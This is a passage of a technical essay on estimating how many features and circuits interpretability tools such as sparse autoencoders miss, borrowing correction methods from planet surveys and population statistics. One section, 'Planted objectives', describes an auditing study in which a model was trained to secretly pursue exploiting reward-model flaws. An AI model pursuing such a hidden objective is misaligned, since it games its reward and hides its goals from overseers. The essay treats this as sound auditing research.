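Interpretability researchers have no list of a language model's features to check an SAE against, but they can make a partial list for a model trained on a game. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small transformers, one trained only on the moves from 16 million chess games and the other only on the moves from 20 million Othello games. The moves never show the board, but linear probes can read the position of nearly every piece from the models' activations. The researchers therefore had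 hundreds of properties that the models were known to represent, such as "there is a knight on f3", without having planted any in the models.

They trained over 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways. Coverage is how well the best single latent detects each property, averaged over properties. For each latent, they calculated its precision $P$ (the share of its activations that are correct) and its recall $Q$ (the share of true cases it catches), and combined them as

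$$F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}$$

A latent that detects the knight only in one common opening, and catches 30% of cases with no false alarms, would score 0.46. Board reconstruction instead uses all latents that are at least 95% precise for some property and measures how well they recover the position together.

| Score | SAE on an untrained model | Best SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
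| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs captured most of the information about the board, but seldom represented a property with a single latent. Most of the shortfall in coverage therefore comes from features being split across latents rather than missing. Reconstruction was still worse than with the probes, particularly in chess, so the SAEs had lost some information altogether. Coverage varied greatly among strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned. Doubling the number of latents improved both coverage and reconstruction, even though the usual measures of fidelity hardly changed.

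These scores also depend on the researchers' list. The models mostly represent pieces as "mine" or "yours", not as white or black, so Karvonen and colleagues used only positions where white was about to move and "mine" always meant white. If they had not known this, they would have counted many features as missing when only their description was wrong.

### Artificial activations with known features

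Artificial activations allow a stricter test because researchers choose every feature. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues described earlier, most SAEs found 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. One type, the Matryoshka SAE, must reconstruct activations with small subsets of its latents as well as with all of them. It found slightly more features of medium frequency than the others did but missed some of the most common ones.

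The features in that test were independent, while real ones tend to occur together. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger dataset in which features also occur together. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each and tested each latent as a detector of the feature it matched best.

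The best type of SAE, Matryoshka, reached an average $F_1$ of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the true labels reached 0.974, so the SAEs failed to extract information that was available. Allowing more latents to be active improved recall but reduced precision, the same trade-off that Kepler's astronomers faced. Another type, which picks its active latents one at a time, explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, this type explained even more variance but matched the true features even less well.

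An $F_1$ of 0.88 is an average over latents, so it describes only the features that the SAE found and does not mean that the SAE found 88% of all features. With 4,096 latents, an SAE can give at most a quarter of the 16,384 features a latent of their own. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which uses the same dataset, assumes that these are roughly the 4,096 most common features, so the other 12,288 mostly have no latent of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the SAEs too small on purpose, because SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are features to represent.

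Vafaii and colleagues used this benchmark to test their training method, which compensates for rarity. They report that it detected rare features with few misses or false alarms and needed far fewer training examples than ordinary SAEs. But the benchmark's rare features are much more common than the rare concepts in a language model. The rarest features in the standard version of the dataset are active in about one example in 2,000, so a training run of 200 million examples contains about 100,000 cases of each. The concepts at the limit of detection in Claude 3 Sonnet occurred about once in 12 million words. The result shows that the method helps with moderately rare features, but testing it on very rare ones would require a different dataset.

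Settings affect the detection rate as much here as they do for Kepler's software. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a training method that requires a rough estimate of how often features occur. On artificial data with 128 features, it recovered all of them when its assumed frequencies covered the true range and 3.9% when they didn't. No one knows the true range for a language model, so we can't tell from either figure how well the method would do on one.

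### Planted circuits

An SAE test shows whether a tool finds the parts of a mechanism. To test whether a tool finds the mechanism itself, researchers need a network whose circuit they already know. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, produces one by translating a short human-written program directly into a transformer's weights, so every step of the program has a known location in the network.

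Compiled weights look little like trained ones, so these circuits might be unusually easy or unusually hard to detect. *InterpBench* (2024) instead trains 85 transformers to follow the circuits of Tracr programs. During training, the researchers replace a component's output on one input with its output on another, and penalise the network unless its answer changes as it would in the program. They also penalise any effect from components outside the circuit. Another model, with six layers of four attention heads, implements a simplified version of the circuit that GPT-2 uses to identify indirect objects.

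Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this kind for *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, because measuring precision and recall requires a known circuit. They score a method by the probability that it ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. For ordinary language models, they can only test how much of the behaviour a proposed circuit preserves. This test can't show that the circuit is complete, since a circuit may preserve the behaviour while leaving out a backup route.

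Planted circuits of this kind are made of whole attention heads and MLPs, and the training discourages the rest of the network from contributing. Finding them shows that a method can pick the right components from a short list, but not that it can separate thousands of overlapping features within one component or find a mechanism with several redundant routes. Attribution graphs and ablation have trouble with these harder cases. In a separate part of *MIB* that uses ordinary language models, SAE latents were no better than individual neurons for locating the variables in a computation, while a method trained with labels did best.

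### Planted objectives

In March 2025, Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic planted a behaviour closer to what safety researchers want to find. They trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in reward models, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams found it, using SAEs, searches of the training data and conversations designed to expose the behaviour. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

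Auditing exercises like this test the whole process, including whether people notice and correctly interpret what a tool shows them. But one objective and four teams are too few to give a detection rate, and the teams combined several methods, so we can't tell how much the SAEs contributed. The objective was also unusually easy to detect in some ways. The training data included documents that described the flaws explicitly, and in the similar model that Lindsey and colleagues studied, a latent for the flaws was active in every chat-formatted prompt. This is like testing a planet survey with a giant planet on a short orbit. An objective that affected one conversation in a million would be a much harder test.

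### Random networks and random dictionaries

The counterpart of Kepler's inverted data is an untrained network. If a tool finds convincing mechanisms there, similar findings in a trained network are weaker evidence than they look.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues similarly took BERT, a language model, set its weights to random values, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They found several directions in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe also predicted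 whether a review was positive better than chance.

A probe can learn to correctly recognise words like "terrible" even in a random network, because the network still gives different words different activations. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to compute sentiment. Méloux and colleagues propose repeating every analysis on a randomised copy of the network and reporting only what exceeds the result there. For probes, this removed some false findings and made others look much smaller, though they call the test a very low bar.

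SAEs have the same problem. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs on untrained transformers scored about as well on average for interpretability, in several settings, as SAEs on trained ones. In the board-game experiments, however, SAEs on untrained models could reconstruct almost none of the board. The difference in tests probably explains this. Many latents that respond to a particular word are easy to describe, and a random network has plenty of them, but recovering a chess position requires something the network has computed.

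Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE and left the language model intact. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B in which the latents' directions had to stay close to their random starting values, and compared them with ordinary SAEs on four standard tests:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Nearly random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, as rated by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
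| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The "nearly random" directions could still be partly learned. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which left up to 36% of each direction's squared length free to be learned. With the directions completely fixed, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6, so learning the directions matters for those two tests. But a single latent still detected concepts about as well as in an ordinary SAE, probably because some of the 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by chance.

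These comparisons don't yet give a purity like Kepler's, because they compare average scores instead of counting accepted and rejected latents. The purity would depend heavily on the choice of control. Suppose a researcher accepts any latent with an interpretability score above 0.7, and 900 of 1,000 latents pass. In another of Korznikov and colleagues' controls, which fixed the pattern of inputs that each latent responds to, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. If false latents resemble these, $E$ is 70% and Kepler's formula gives a purity of 95%. If they resemble a control in which 90% of latents pass, $E$ is 10% and the purity is zero.

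Kepler's astronomers narrowed this range by checking that their simulated false alarms failed the same vetting tests as often as the real ones. The knockoff variables described earlier apply the same principle. A random network is a cruder control because it removes both the learned features and the interference between them, which is a main cause of false activations.

Researchers can check the tests themselves in a similar way. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* includes a perfect SAE built from the true features and three deliberately broken ones, one of which has its directions shuffled among its latents. A test that scores the broken SAEs about as highly as the perfect one can't measure purity.

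### Are planted signals too easy to find?

A recovery rate applies only to natural signals that resemble the planted ones. None of the confirmed planets that orbit two stars are in the final Kepler catalogue, although astronomers had already found several in Kepler's own data. Their transits come at irregular intervals, and the search software looks for regular ones. The planted planets all had regular orbits, so even a perfect recovery rate would not have shown how well the software detects planets that orbit two stars. Thompson and colleagues warn that the catalogue can't be used to estimate how common such planets are.

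Artificial activations have a similar limitation. In *SynthSAEBench*, every feature is a single direction, as SAEs assume. The dataset has no circles, curved shapes or computations spread over many dimensions. Its features also have similar strengths, averaging 5 for the most common and 4 for the rarest, so it tests the effect of frequency well but barely tests the effect of strength. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a minimum standard. An SAE that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a language model, but one that succeeds may still fail there. They also point out that real networks may contain structure that nobody has thought to include.

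Artificial data can also be too hard. The data used by Korznikov and colleagues had about 20 features active at a time in 100 dimensions, or one for every 5. An SAE with an L0 of 60 on Gemma 2 2B has one active latent for every 38 dimensions. If the model's own features are about that sparse, they interfere with one another much less than the artificial ones, and the 7–9% recovery rate could underestimate how many of the model's features of the same frequency an SAE would recover. Artificial benchmarks are therefore better for comparing tools and showing which kinds of feature those tools miss than for estimating what share of a real model's features they find.

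### What would a realistic injection into a language model need?

Researchers could inject a feature with little compute by adding a chosen direction to a real model's activations on chosen tokens, then train an SAE on the result. This would keep the model's natural features and let researchers vary how often and how strongly the added feature appears. But no later layer would use the added feature, and a random direction would probably overlap less with neighbouring features than a natural one does.

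A more realistic method is to put the signal in the training text and let training determine how the model represents it. For example, researchers could train a model on text that includes several thousand invented facts and rules, each appearing at a controlled frequency. They would then need to confirm from the model's behaviour that it had learned each one, so that they don't count a tool as missing something the model never learned. Kepler's astronomers made a similar choice about where to add their signals. They added most of them to the brightness measurements, which took little enough computation to allow hundreds of thousands of tests on a single star. They also added some to the camera's calibrated images, which took more computation but included the later processing steps that might distort a transit.

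To measure a recovery rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, researchers need about 100 planted signals of each kind. Testing every combination of five levels of frequency and five levels of effect on behaviour would take 2,500. The planted signals would have to include some that are too rare or weak for the tool to find, and kinds that the tool may be unable to express, such as mechanisms that work through attention or have backups. Planting them all in one model would save money, but the signals might interfere with one another. The Kepler team planted only one simulated planet per star in its main test, and earlier work had found that several signals in the same data could make each harder to detect.

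The largest obstacle may be that people have to interpret the results. Early in the Kepler mission, astronomers judged each signal by eye, which they could not have done for 146,295 simulated planets. Christiansen and colleagues call removing people from the process the most important step towards measuring its detection rate. Interpretability researchers still manually choose prompts, group latents and decide which graphs make sense. Until they can automate those steps, they can measure how often an SAE learns a latent for a planted feature, but not how often researchers would find the mechanism.

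## How can findings be corrected once detection rates are known?

A detection rate shows how many features in the model each detected feature represents. If an SAE detects one in ten features of some kind, each one it finds represents about ten, itself and nine that the SAE missed. Survey statisticians have long used this reasoning to estimate totals from samples that over-represent some members of a population.

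### Weighting each find by its detection rate

Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed an estimator that works for any set of known selection probabilities. If member $k$ of a population has a value $y_k$ and a probability $\pi_k$ of entering the sample $s$, the estimated total for the population is

$$\hat{Y} = \sum_{k \in s} \frac{y_k}{\pi_k}$$

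This estimate is correct on average, because member $k$ adds $y_k/\pi_k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and otherwise adds nothing, so its expected contribution is $y_k$. Setting every $y_k$ to 1 gives an estimate of the number of members.

Imagine that researchers have planted signals and found that an SAE detects 95% of common features, 50% of uncommon ones and 10% of rare ones. They then count the features it finds in each frequency band:

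| Band | Found | Detection rate | Estimated number | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 190 | 0.95 | 200 | 3 |
| Uncommon | 100 | 0.5 | 200 | 14 |
| Rare | 20 | 0.1 | 200 | 42 |

Common features make up 61% of the 310 in the catalogue but only a third of the estimated 600 in the model.

The standard errors come from the luck involved in detection. If each of $N$ features has an independent chance $\pi$ of detection, the standard error of the estimated number is

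$$\sqrt{\frac{N(1-\pi)}{\pi}}$$

The estimates for the common and rare bands are both 200, but the rare one is 13 times less precise, because each additional feature found adds 10 to the rare estimate and only 1.05 to the common one. The total of 600 has a standard error of 45, and nearly all of that error comes from the rare band.

These errors don't include uncertainty in the detection rates themselves. If the true rate for rare features is 0.05, there are 400 of them and common features make up 25% of the population, but if it is 0.2, there are only 100 and the common share is 40%. Lowering the rate for common features from 0.95 to 0.90 has little effect, raising their estimated number from 200 to 211.

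A detection rate of 0.1 is also hard to measure precisely enough for this correction. If researchers plant 100 rare features and the SAE recovers 10, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 5.5% to 17%. Dividing the 20 rare features found by these rates gives a total of between about 115 and 360. The standard error of the estimated total is about 73 when it includes both this uncertainty and chance variation in the number found, compared with 42 if the rate were known exactly. Measuring the rate with a standard error of one tenth of its value would take about 900 planted features.

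### Schmidt's 1/Vmax method

Astronomers can sometimes calculate a detection rate instead of measuring it. Maarten Schmidt did this for quasars in *Space Distribution and Luminosity Functions of Quasi-Stellar Radio Sources* (1968). For each quasar, he worked out $V_{\max}$, the volume of space in which the survey could have detected it. If quasars are evenly spread through a total volume $V_{\text{total}}$, the chance that one of a given luminosity lies close enough to detect is $V_{\max}/V_{\text{total}}$. Horvitz and Thompson's formula then gives it a weight of $V_{\text{total}}/V_{\max}$, and dividing by $V_{\text{total}}$ gives the number per unit of volume:

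$$\Phi = \sum_i \frac{1}{V_{\max,i}}$$

If one quasar is visible to twice the distance of another, it can be detected in eight times the volume, so astronomers give it an eighth of the weight. If a survey detects only some of the objects within range, they multiply each part of the volume by the detection rate there, as *The Active Galactic Nuclei in the Hobby-Eberly Telescope Dark Energy Experiment Survey* (2022) does.

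The same calculation works for features if their frequencies follow Zipf's law. As shown earlier, an SAE's chance of finding a feature of strength $m$ is then proportional to $m^2$, so the feature's weight is proportional to $1/m^2$. A feature twice as strong as another would get a quarter of the other's weight, which would cancel the bias towards strong features.

Schmidt's method also comes with a check, described in *Shedding Light on the Galaxy Luminosity Function* (2011), a review of these methods. If $V$ is the volume out to an object's actual distance, $V/V_{\max}$ should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its average over $N$ objects should be 0.5, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{12N}$. For a feature, the ratio is $c/(p\,m^2)$, where $c$ is the smallest $p\,m^2$ (frequency times squared strength) that the SAE can detect. The average for 1,200 features should therefore be within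 about 0.02 of 0.5. An average well below 0.5 could mean that the SAE misses many features just above its supposed limit, or that rare features are scarcer than Zipf's law implies. The check can't distinguish between these explanations.

The formula makes the strong assumption that objects are spread evenly through space. Galaxies cluster, which biases the results, and Schmidt found that the density of quasars at a redshift of 1 was 80 to 150 times the density nearby, depending on the cosmological model. When density changes with distance, researchers have to weight the volume in the formula by density. Nobody has established that a language model's features follow Zipf's law, so a researcher using this method would have to show that the result holds under other assumptions.

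### Fitting a model of the population

Another approach is to propose a model of the whole population, calculate what the tool would detect if the model were true, and compare this with what it did detect. Let $\theta$ be an object's properties, $p(\theta \mid \lambda)$ the distribution of those properties in a population described by parameters $\lambda$, and $p_{\text{det}}(\theta)$ the selection function. If researchers measure the properties exactly, the likelihood of the $n$ objects detected is

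$$\mathcal{L}(\lambda) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(\theta_i \mid \lambda)}{\int p(\theta \mid \lambda)\,p_{\text{det}}(\theta)\,d\theta}$$

*Extracting distribution parameters from multiple uncertain observations with selection biases* (Mandel, Farr and Gair, 2018) describes the integral as the fraction of the population that the survey would detect. Dividing by this fraction penalises models that predict many detectable objects the survey didn't find.

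In the three-band example, $\lambda$ is the share of features in each band. If the model's features had the same shares as the catalogue, with 61% of them common, the SAE would detect 75% of them, and 78% of those it detected would be common. Only 61% of the catalogue is common, so these shares fit badly. If each band held a third of the features, the SAE would detect 52% of them, and 61% of those would be common, as in the catalogue. No other shares fit better, so the likelihood approach agrees with simple weighting here.

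Simple weighting and the likelihood approach give different estimates when the detection rate varies within a band. Simple weighting uses each feature's detection rate, so one lucky find with a rate of 0.01 counts as 100 features. The likelihood approach divides the number of features found in the band by the average rate across it, which is less sensitive to luck. Foreman-Mackey, Hogg and Morton (2014), in *Exoplanet population inference and the abundance of Earth analogs*, showed that the likelihood approach always gives a less variable estimate.

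Foreman-Mackey and colleagues applied the approach to a catalogue of planets from 42,557 Sun-like stars, using detection rates measured with planted signals. The catalogue had no Earth-sized planets with one-year orbits, so any estimate of how common they are had to extrapolate from other planets. An earlier analysis had assumed that small planets were equally common at all orbital periods (on a logarithmic scale) and estimated a rate of 0.12 per star for each unit of log period and log size. Foreman-Mackey and colleagues assumed only that the rate changes smoothly with period and size, and got about 0.02 with a large uncertainty. Both analyses corrected for detection, so the sixfold difference shows how much the estimate can depend on assumptions where there are no detections.

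### Measurement error and large catalogues

The likelihood approach can also allow for uncertainty about each object's properties. If $d_i$ is the measurement of object $i$, the numerator becomes an average over the properties it might have:

$$\int p(d_i \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid \lambda)\,d\theta$$

The detection rate $p_{\text{det}}(\theta)$ belongs only in the denominator, not inside this integral. An astronomer usually detects an object and measures its brightness from the same data, and data from a detected object have by definition passed the threshold. Mandel and colleagues say the most common mistake is to multiply by $p_{\text{det}}(\theta)$ inside the integral on the grounds that the survey had to detect the object.

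Loredo (2004) tested the effect of using the wrong formula for detection rates by simulating surveys of small bodies beyond Neptune in *Accounting for Source Uncertainties in Analyses of Astronomical Survey Data*. With 100 detected bodies per survey, the wrong formula gave biased results that were sometimes close to the truth by chance. With 1,000, the results settled on the wrong answer. The same happened when Loredo left out measurement error. Loredo had made the same mistake with the detection rate in an early analysis of neutrinos from a supernova.

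Researchers studying features may need the opposite rule, with the detection rate in the numerator. This applies if they train an SAE on one set of text and measure each latent's frequency on another, because the new measurement doesn't determine whether the SAE detected the feature. For example, suppose a measurement fits the uncommon and rare bands equally well, and the bands contain equally many features. The feature is then five times as likely to be uncommon as rare, because the SAE detects uncommon features five times as often.

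Errors in measured frequency can be large for rare features. In the earlier example of interference, a feature present on one token in 10,000 had a latent that activated about 11 times too often. Someone who used the latent's frequency as the feature's frequency might put the feature in the uncommon band and give it a weight of 2 instead of 10.

Gravitational-wave astronomers use the likelihood approach to study merging black holes and neutron stars. Heavier pairs produce stronger signals, so they can be detected in a larger volume of space. For relatively light pairs, Mandel and colleagues give this volume as proportional to mass to the power 2.5, so doubling the mass multiplies the volume by 5.7. *GWTC-5.0* (2026), the latest population study from the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA detectors, covers 267 mergers, up from 161 in the previous study. Its results support several distinct groups of black-hole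 pairs.

Errors in the detection rate matter more as the number of detections grows. *Narrow Population Inference Enhanced by Analytical Likelihood Models* (2026), which analyses 257 of these mergers, notes that error in the selection term contributes to the variance of the log-likelihood in proportion to the square of the catalogue's size, because the likelihood is divided by that term once for every object. If the term is 1% too high for one model of the population and correct for another, their relative likelihood is wrong by a factor of 14 with 267 mergers. SAEs can have millions of latents, so errors in the detection rates would often matter much more than chance in which latents are detected.

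### Lynden-Bell's C-minus method

In 1971, Donald Lynden-Bell published a method that requires a known detection limit and two independent properties, such as luminosity and distance. For features, the two properties would be strength and frequency. The method does not require the population to be evenly spread or assume a shape for it.

Consider again an SAE that finds only features with a $p\,m^2$ of at least 0.01. This time, the network has 100 features for each combination of three strengths and three frequencies. The SAE finds the following:

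| Frequency $p$ | Strength 1 | Strength 10 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Total found | 100 | 200 | 300 |

In the totals, strong features appear three times as common as weak ones. C-minus avoids this error by comparing strengths only at frequencies where the SAE can detect both. The SAE can detect features of strength 10 in the top two rows, which contain 200 of them and 200 of strength 100, so these two strengths are equally common. It can detect features of strength 1 only in the top row, which contains 100 of them and 200 stronger ones. Features of strength 1 are therefore half as common as the other two strengths combined, so all three strengths are equally common, as they are in the network.

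The full method adds one feature at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. For feature $i$, let $N_i$ be the number of stronger features found at frequencies where the SAE could also have detected a feature of strength $m_i$. Adding feature $i$ multiplies the estimated number of features at least that strong by $1 + 1/N_i$:

$$\Phi(m) = \Phi(m_1) \prod_{i \geq 2,\; m_i \geq m} \left(1 + \frac{1}{N_i}\right)$$

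The starting value $\Phi(m_1)$ is unknown, so the method gives the relative numbers of strong and weak features but not the total. The estimate is also fragile when few features are available for comparison. If $N_i$ is 4, one feature raises the estimated number by a quarter.

C-minus gives a misleading answer if strength and frequency are related. In *New Statistical Methods for Analysis of Large Surveys*, Petrosian recommends testing for a relationship first, using the same comparison groups. The test ranks each object within its group and combines the ranks into a statistic that should be near 0, with a standard deviation of 1, if the two properties are independent.

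In one simulation, two properties were independent, but a detection limit made them look strongly related, with a statistic above 5. Comparing within groups reduced the statistic to 0.6. In another simulation, one property fell as the other rose, but the limit made them appear to rise together. The statistic was +2.5 without the correction and −4.0 with it. The corrected test also recovered the strength of the relationship, estimating an exponent of −1.51 ± 0.11 when the true value was −1.5.

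If the test shows a relationship, researchers can fit a formula for it, divide it out and apply C-minus to what remains. But the test uses only detected objects. In the table, it could not show whether the network lacked very rare features of strength 1 or 10, because the SAE would have found none either way.

Another difficulty is that the correction needs a sharp limit, but the coverage of concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet rose gradually with frequency. Researchers could set a stricter limit, at a level where the SAE finds almost all planted signals, and discard all features below it. They would lose many real features, including most of the rare ones.

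### Conditions for a correction

All these methods need a known detection rate or limit for the particular SAE and kind of feature, and the rate must be above zero. A rate of 0.01 makes an estimate imprecise, but a rate of zero leaves no detected features to weight. Kelly and colleagues (2008) note that estimates made by counting objects in bins can't extend to regions that the selection function excludes.

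The correction requires detection to depend only on properties that the researchers have measured and included, and this condition is the most likely to fail. Suppose the rare band contains two kinds of feature. An SAE detects 18% of features that occur independently of others, but only 2% of subtypes of a common concept, which it tends to absorb or merge. Researchers who plant equal numbers of each will measure a detection rate of 0.1. If the model actually has 50 independent features and 150 subtypes, the SAE will find about 9 independent features and 3 subtypes. Dividing the total of 12 by 0.1 gives an estimate of 120 features instead of 200.

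The planet catalogue had a similar problem. The search recorded at most one planet per star, so it missed any planet that shared its star with one that was easier to detect. The measured detection rates didn't account for this. Foreman-Mackey and colleagues say that the effects on their results are "not trivial", and that readers should bear them in mind.

False detections also need a correction. If $n$ is the number of finds, $R$ is their purity (the fraction that are real) and $\pi$ is the detection rate, the estimated number of real features is $nR/\pi$. With the 37% purity that Thompson and colleagues measured for Kepler's weak long-period signals, the estimate from the 20 rare finds would fall from 200 features to 74. Purity is often lowest where the detection rate is low and the weights are therefore largest, so ignoring it can exaggerate the number of rare features.

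### Which interpretability claims could be corrected now?

Three kinds of claim are good candidates, though each needs different data:

| Claim | Weight | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of features of some kind | One divided by the feature's detection rate | Detection rates and purity by kind and frequency, and a rule for combining split latents |
| Average effect of features on a behaviour | One divided by the feature's detection rate | The same, plus effects measured on new prompts |
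| Share of prompts with a traceable circuit | One divided by the prompt's chance of selection | Prompts chosen at random and a record of every attempt |

The share of prompts with a traceable circuit is the easiest figure to correct, because researchers control which prompts they try. Lindsey and colleagues' success rate of about a quarter can't be reweighted to estimate the rate for ordinary text, because their prompts had no known selection probabilities. A new study could solve this by sampling prompts from a defined set with known probabilities. For example, suppose 90% of the prompts in the set are short and 10% are long, and a team tests 100 of each. If the team traces circuits for 40 short prompts and 5 long ones, the success rate in the sample is 22.5%, but weighting each group by its share of the set gives $0.9 \times 0.40 + 0.1 \times 0.05$, or 36.5%. The team would have to decide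 beforehand what counts as a traceable circuit.

Correcting the estimated share of features of a given kind is harder. If researchers have a complete list, such as the chemical elements, they can check every item and don't need weights. Weights are useful for open-ended kinds, such as features related to deception, but the detection rates have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from listed concepts of similar frequency. Templeton and colleagues' results offer some support for this, since the frequency threshold was similar in all four of their categories. But those categories all contained concrete things, and abstract concepts might have different rates. Researchers would also need either to count the eleven latents for San Francisco as one feature, or to count each separately and plant equally specific signals.

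Average effects can be corrected with the same detection rates, by weighting each found feature's effect by the inverse of its detection rate. In the three-band example, suppose switching off a common feature changes some behaviour by 1 unit on average when the feature is active, an uncommon one by 2 and a rare one by 4. The average effect is 1.5 among the features found, but 2.3 after weighting. The 20 rare features now carry a third of the weight, so the weighted average is only about as precise as an unweighted average of 138 features, assuming that effects vary by the same amount within each band. If researchers also selected features for their large effects, the detection rates have to include the chance of passing that selection. Otherwise, weighting could exaggerate the average effect further.

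Lindsey and colleagues found latents for a planned rhyme in about half of poems, and a different correction applies to this share. Suppose their method detects planning in 70% of poems where it occurs and wrongly reports it in 5% of the others. If the model plans its rhymes in a fraction $x$ of poems, the method reports planning in $0.70x + 0.05(1-x)$ of them. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives an $x$ of about 69%. To measure the two rates, researchers would need poems for which they already knew whether the model had planned, perhaps from models trained to plan their rhymes or to improvise them.

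## What can be said about mechanisms that no tool has detected?

Weighting can't correct for a kind of mechanism that a tool can never detect. The first attribution graphs, for example, could not show what determines which tokens an attention head attends to. Researchers using them would have found the same mechanisms however many of this kind the model had, and tracing more prompts wouldn't have helped.

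A tool can miss other mechanisms that it could have found, because they are rare or because its training happened to produce different latents. Repeating the search gives some evidence of how many such mechanisms there are.

### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second group. If they mark $n_1$ animals, and $m$ of the $n_2$ animals in the second catch have marks, then $m/n_2$ should be close to the share of the whole population that they marked. This gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the population:

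$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

With catches of 50 and 40 animals and 10 in both, the estimate is 200.

Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights resemble two such catches. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each latent in one SAE with a single latent in the other. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. For SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared. The formula then gives

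$$\hat{N} = \frac{131{,}072^2}{0.30 \times 131{,}072} \approx 437{,}000$$

features, of which the two SAEs together would have found about half.

This estimate is too low because it assumes that every feature is equally likely to turn up in a run and that the runs are independent. Both runs are more likely to find the same common, strong features, which makes the overlap larger. Suppose a model has 100 easy features, which each run finds 90% of the time, and 900 hard ones, which each run finds 10% of the time. On average, a run finds 180 features and shares 90 of them with the other run, so the formula gives 360 instead of 1,000. In the extreme case, both runs would find exactly the 131,072 most common features, and the estimate would be 131,072 however many rarer features the model had.

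Epidemiologists have the same problem when they compare two disease registers. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* notes that milder cases of whooping cough are less likely to reach any register, because doctors test for them less often. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* states that checking whether two sources depend on each other always requires at least a third source.

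Paulo and Belrose's experiments on a smaller model, Pythia-160M, allow such a check. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each shared 42% of them. If every feature had a 42% chance of appearing in each run, there would be about 78,000 features in total, and only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, of one SAE's latents would be missing from all of eight further runs. But when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of each one's latents had no match in any of the others. That is about 103,000 latents found only once, which is more than the estimated total number of features.

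Some of these unmatched latents respond to clear patterns. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a second run had no similar latent. The latents that activated most often tended to appear in all nine SAEs, and those that activated least often tended to appear in only one, although many unmatched latents activated fairly often.

But an unmatched latent may not represent a new feature, and this pushes the estimate up. If two runs represent the same feature with directions whose similarity is 0.6, the comparison counts two features. Feature splitting has a similar effect. If the two Llama SAEs had captured exactly the same features but split most of them differently, the formula could still have given 437,000 when the right answer was at most 131,072.

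The estimate also depends on how the SAE is trained, even when the language model stays the same. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, so the Lincoln-Petersen estimate would fall by a factor of more than 14. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes SAEs with only 15 latents, which matched 93.3% of the time across five seeds. The same formula would give an estimate of 16 features.

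The figure of 437,000 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound. Training more SAEs of the same type would measure more precisely how much they differ, but it would not remove the biases they share. A search with different weaknesses, such as a set of probes for concepts chosen in advance, would be a better second sample.

### Predicting what another search would find

In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he might find on a second trip. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) separates this question from the harder one of how many species exist.

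The species that appear only once or twice in a sample contain most of the information about those that don't appear at all. If $f_1$ species appear exactly once among $n$ animals, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is $f_1/n$. To estimate the total number of species, ecologists often use a formula by Anne Chao, in which $S_{\text{obs}}$ is the number of species observed and $f_2$ is the number that appear exactly twice:

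$$\hat{S} = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

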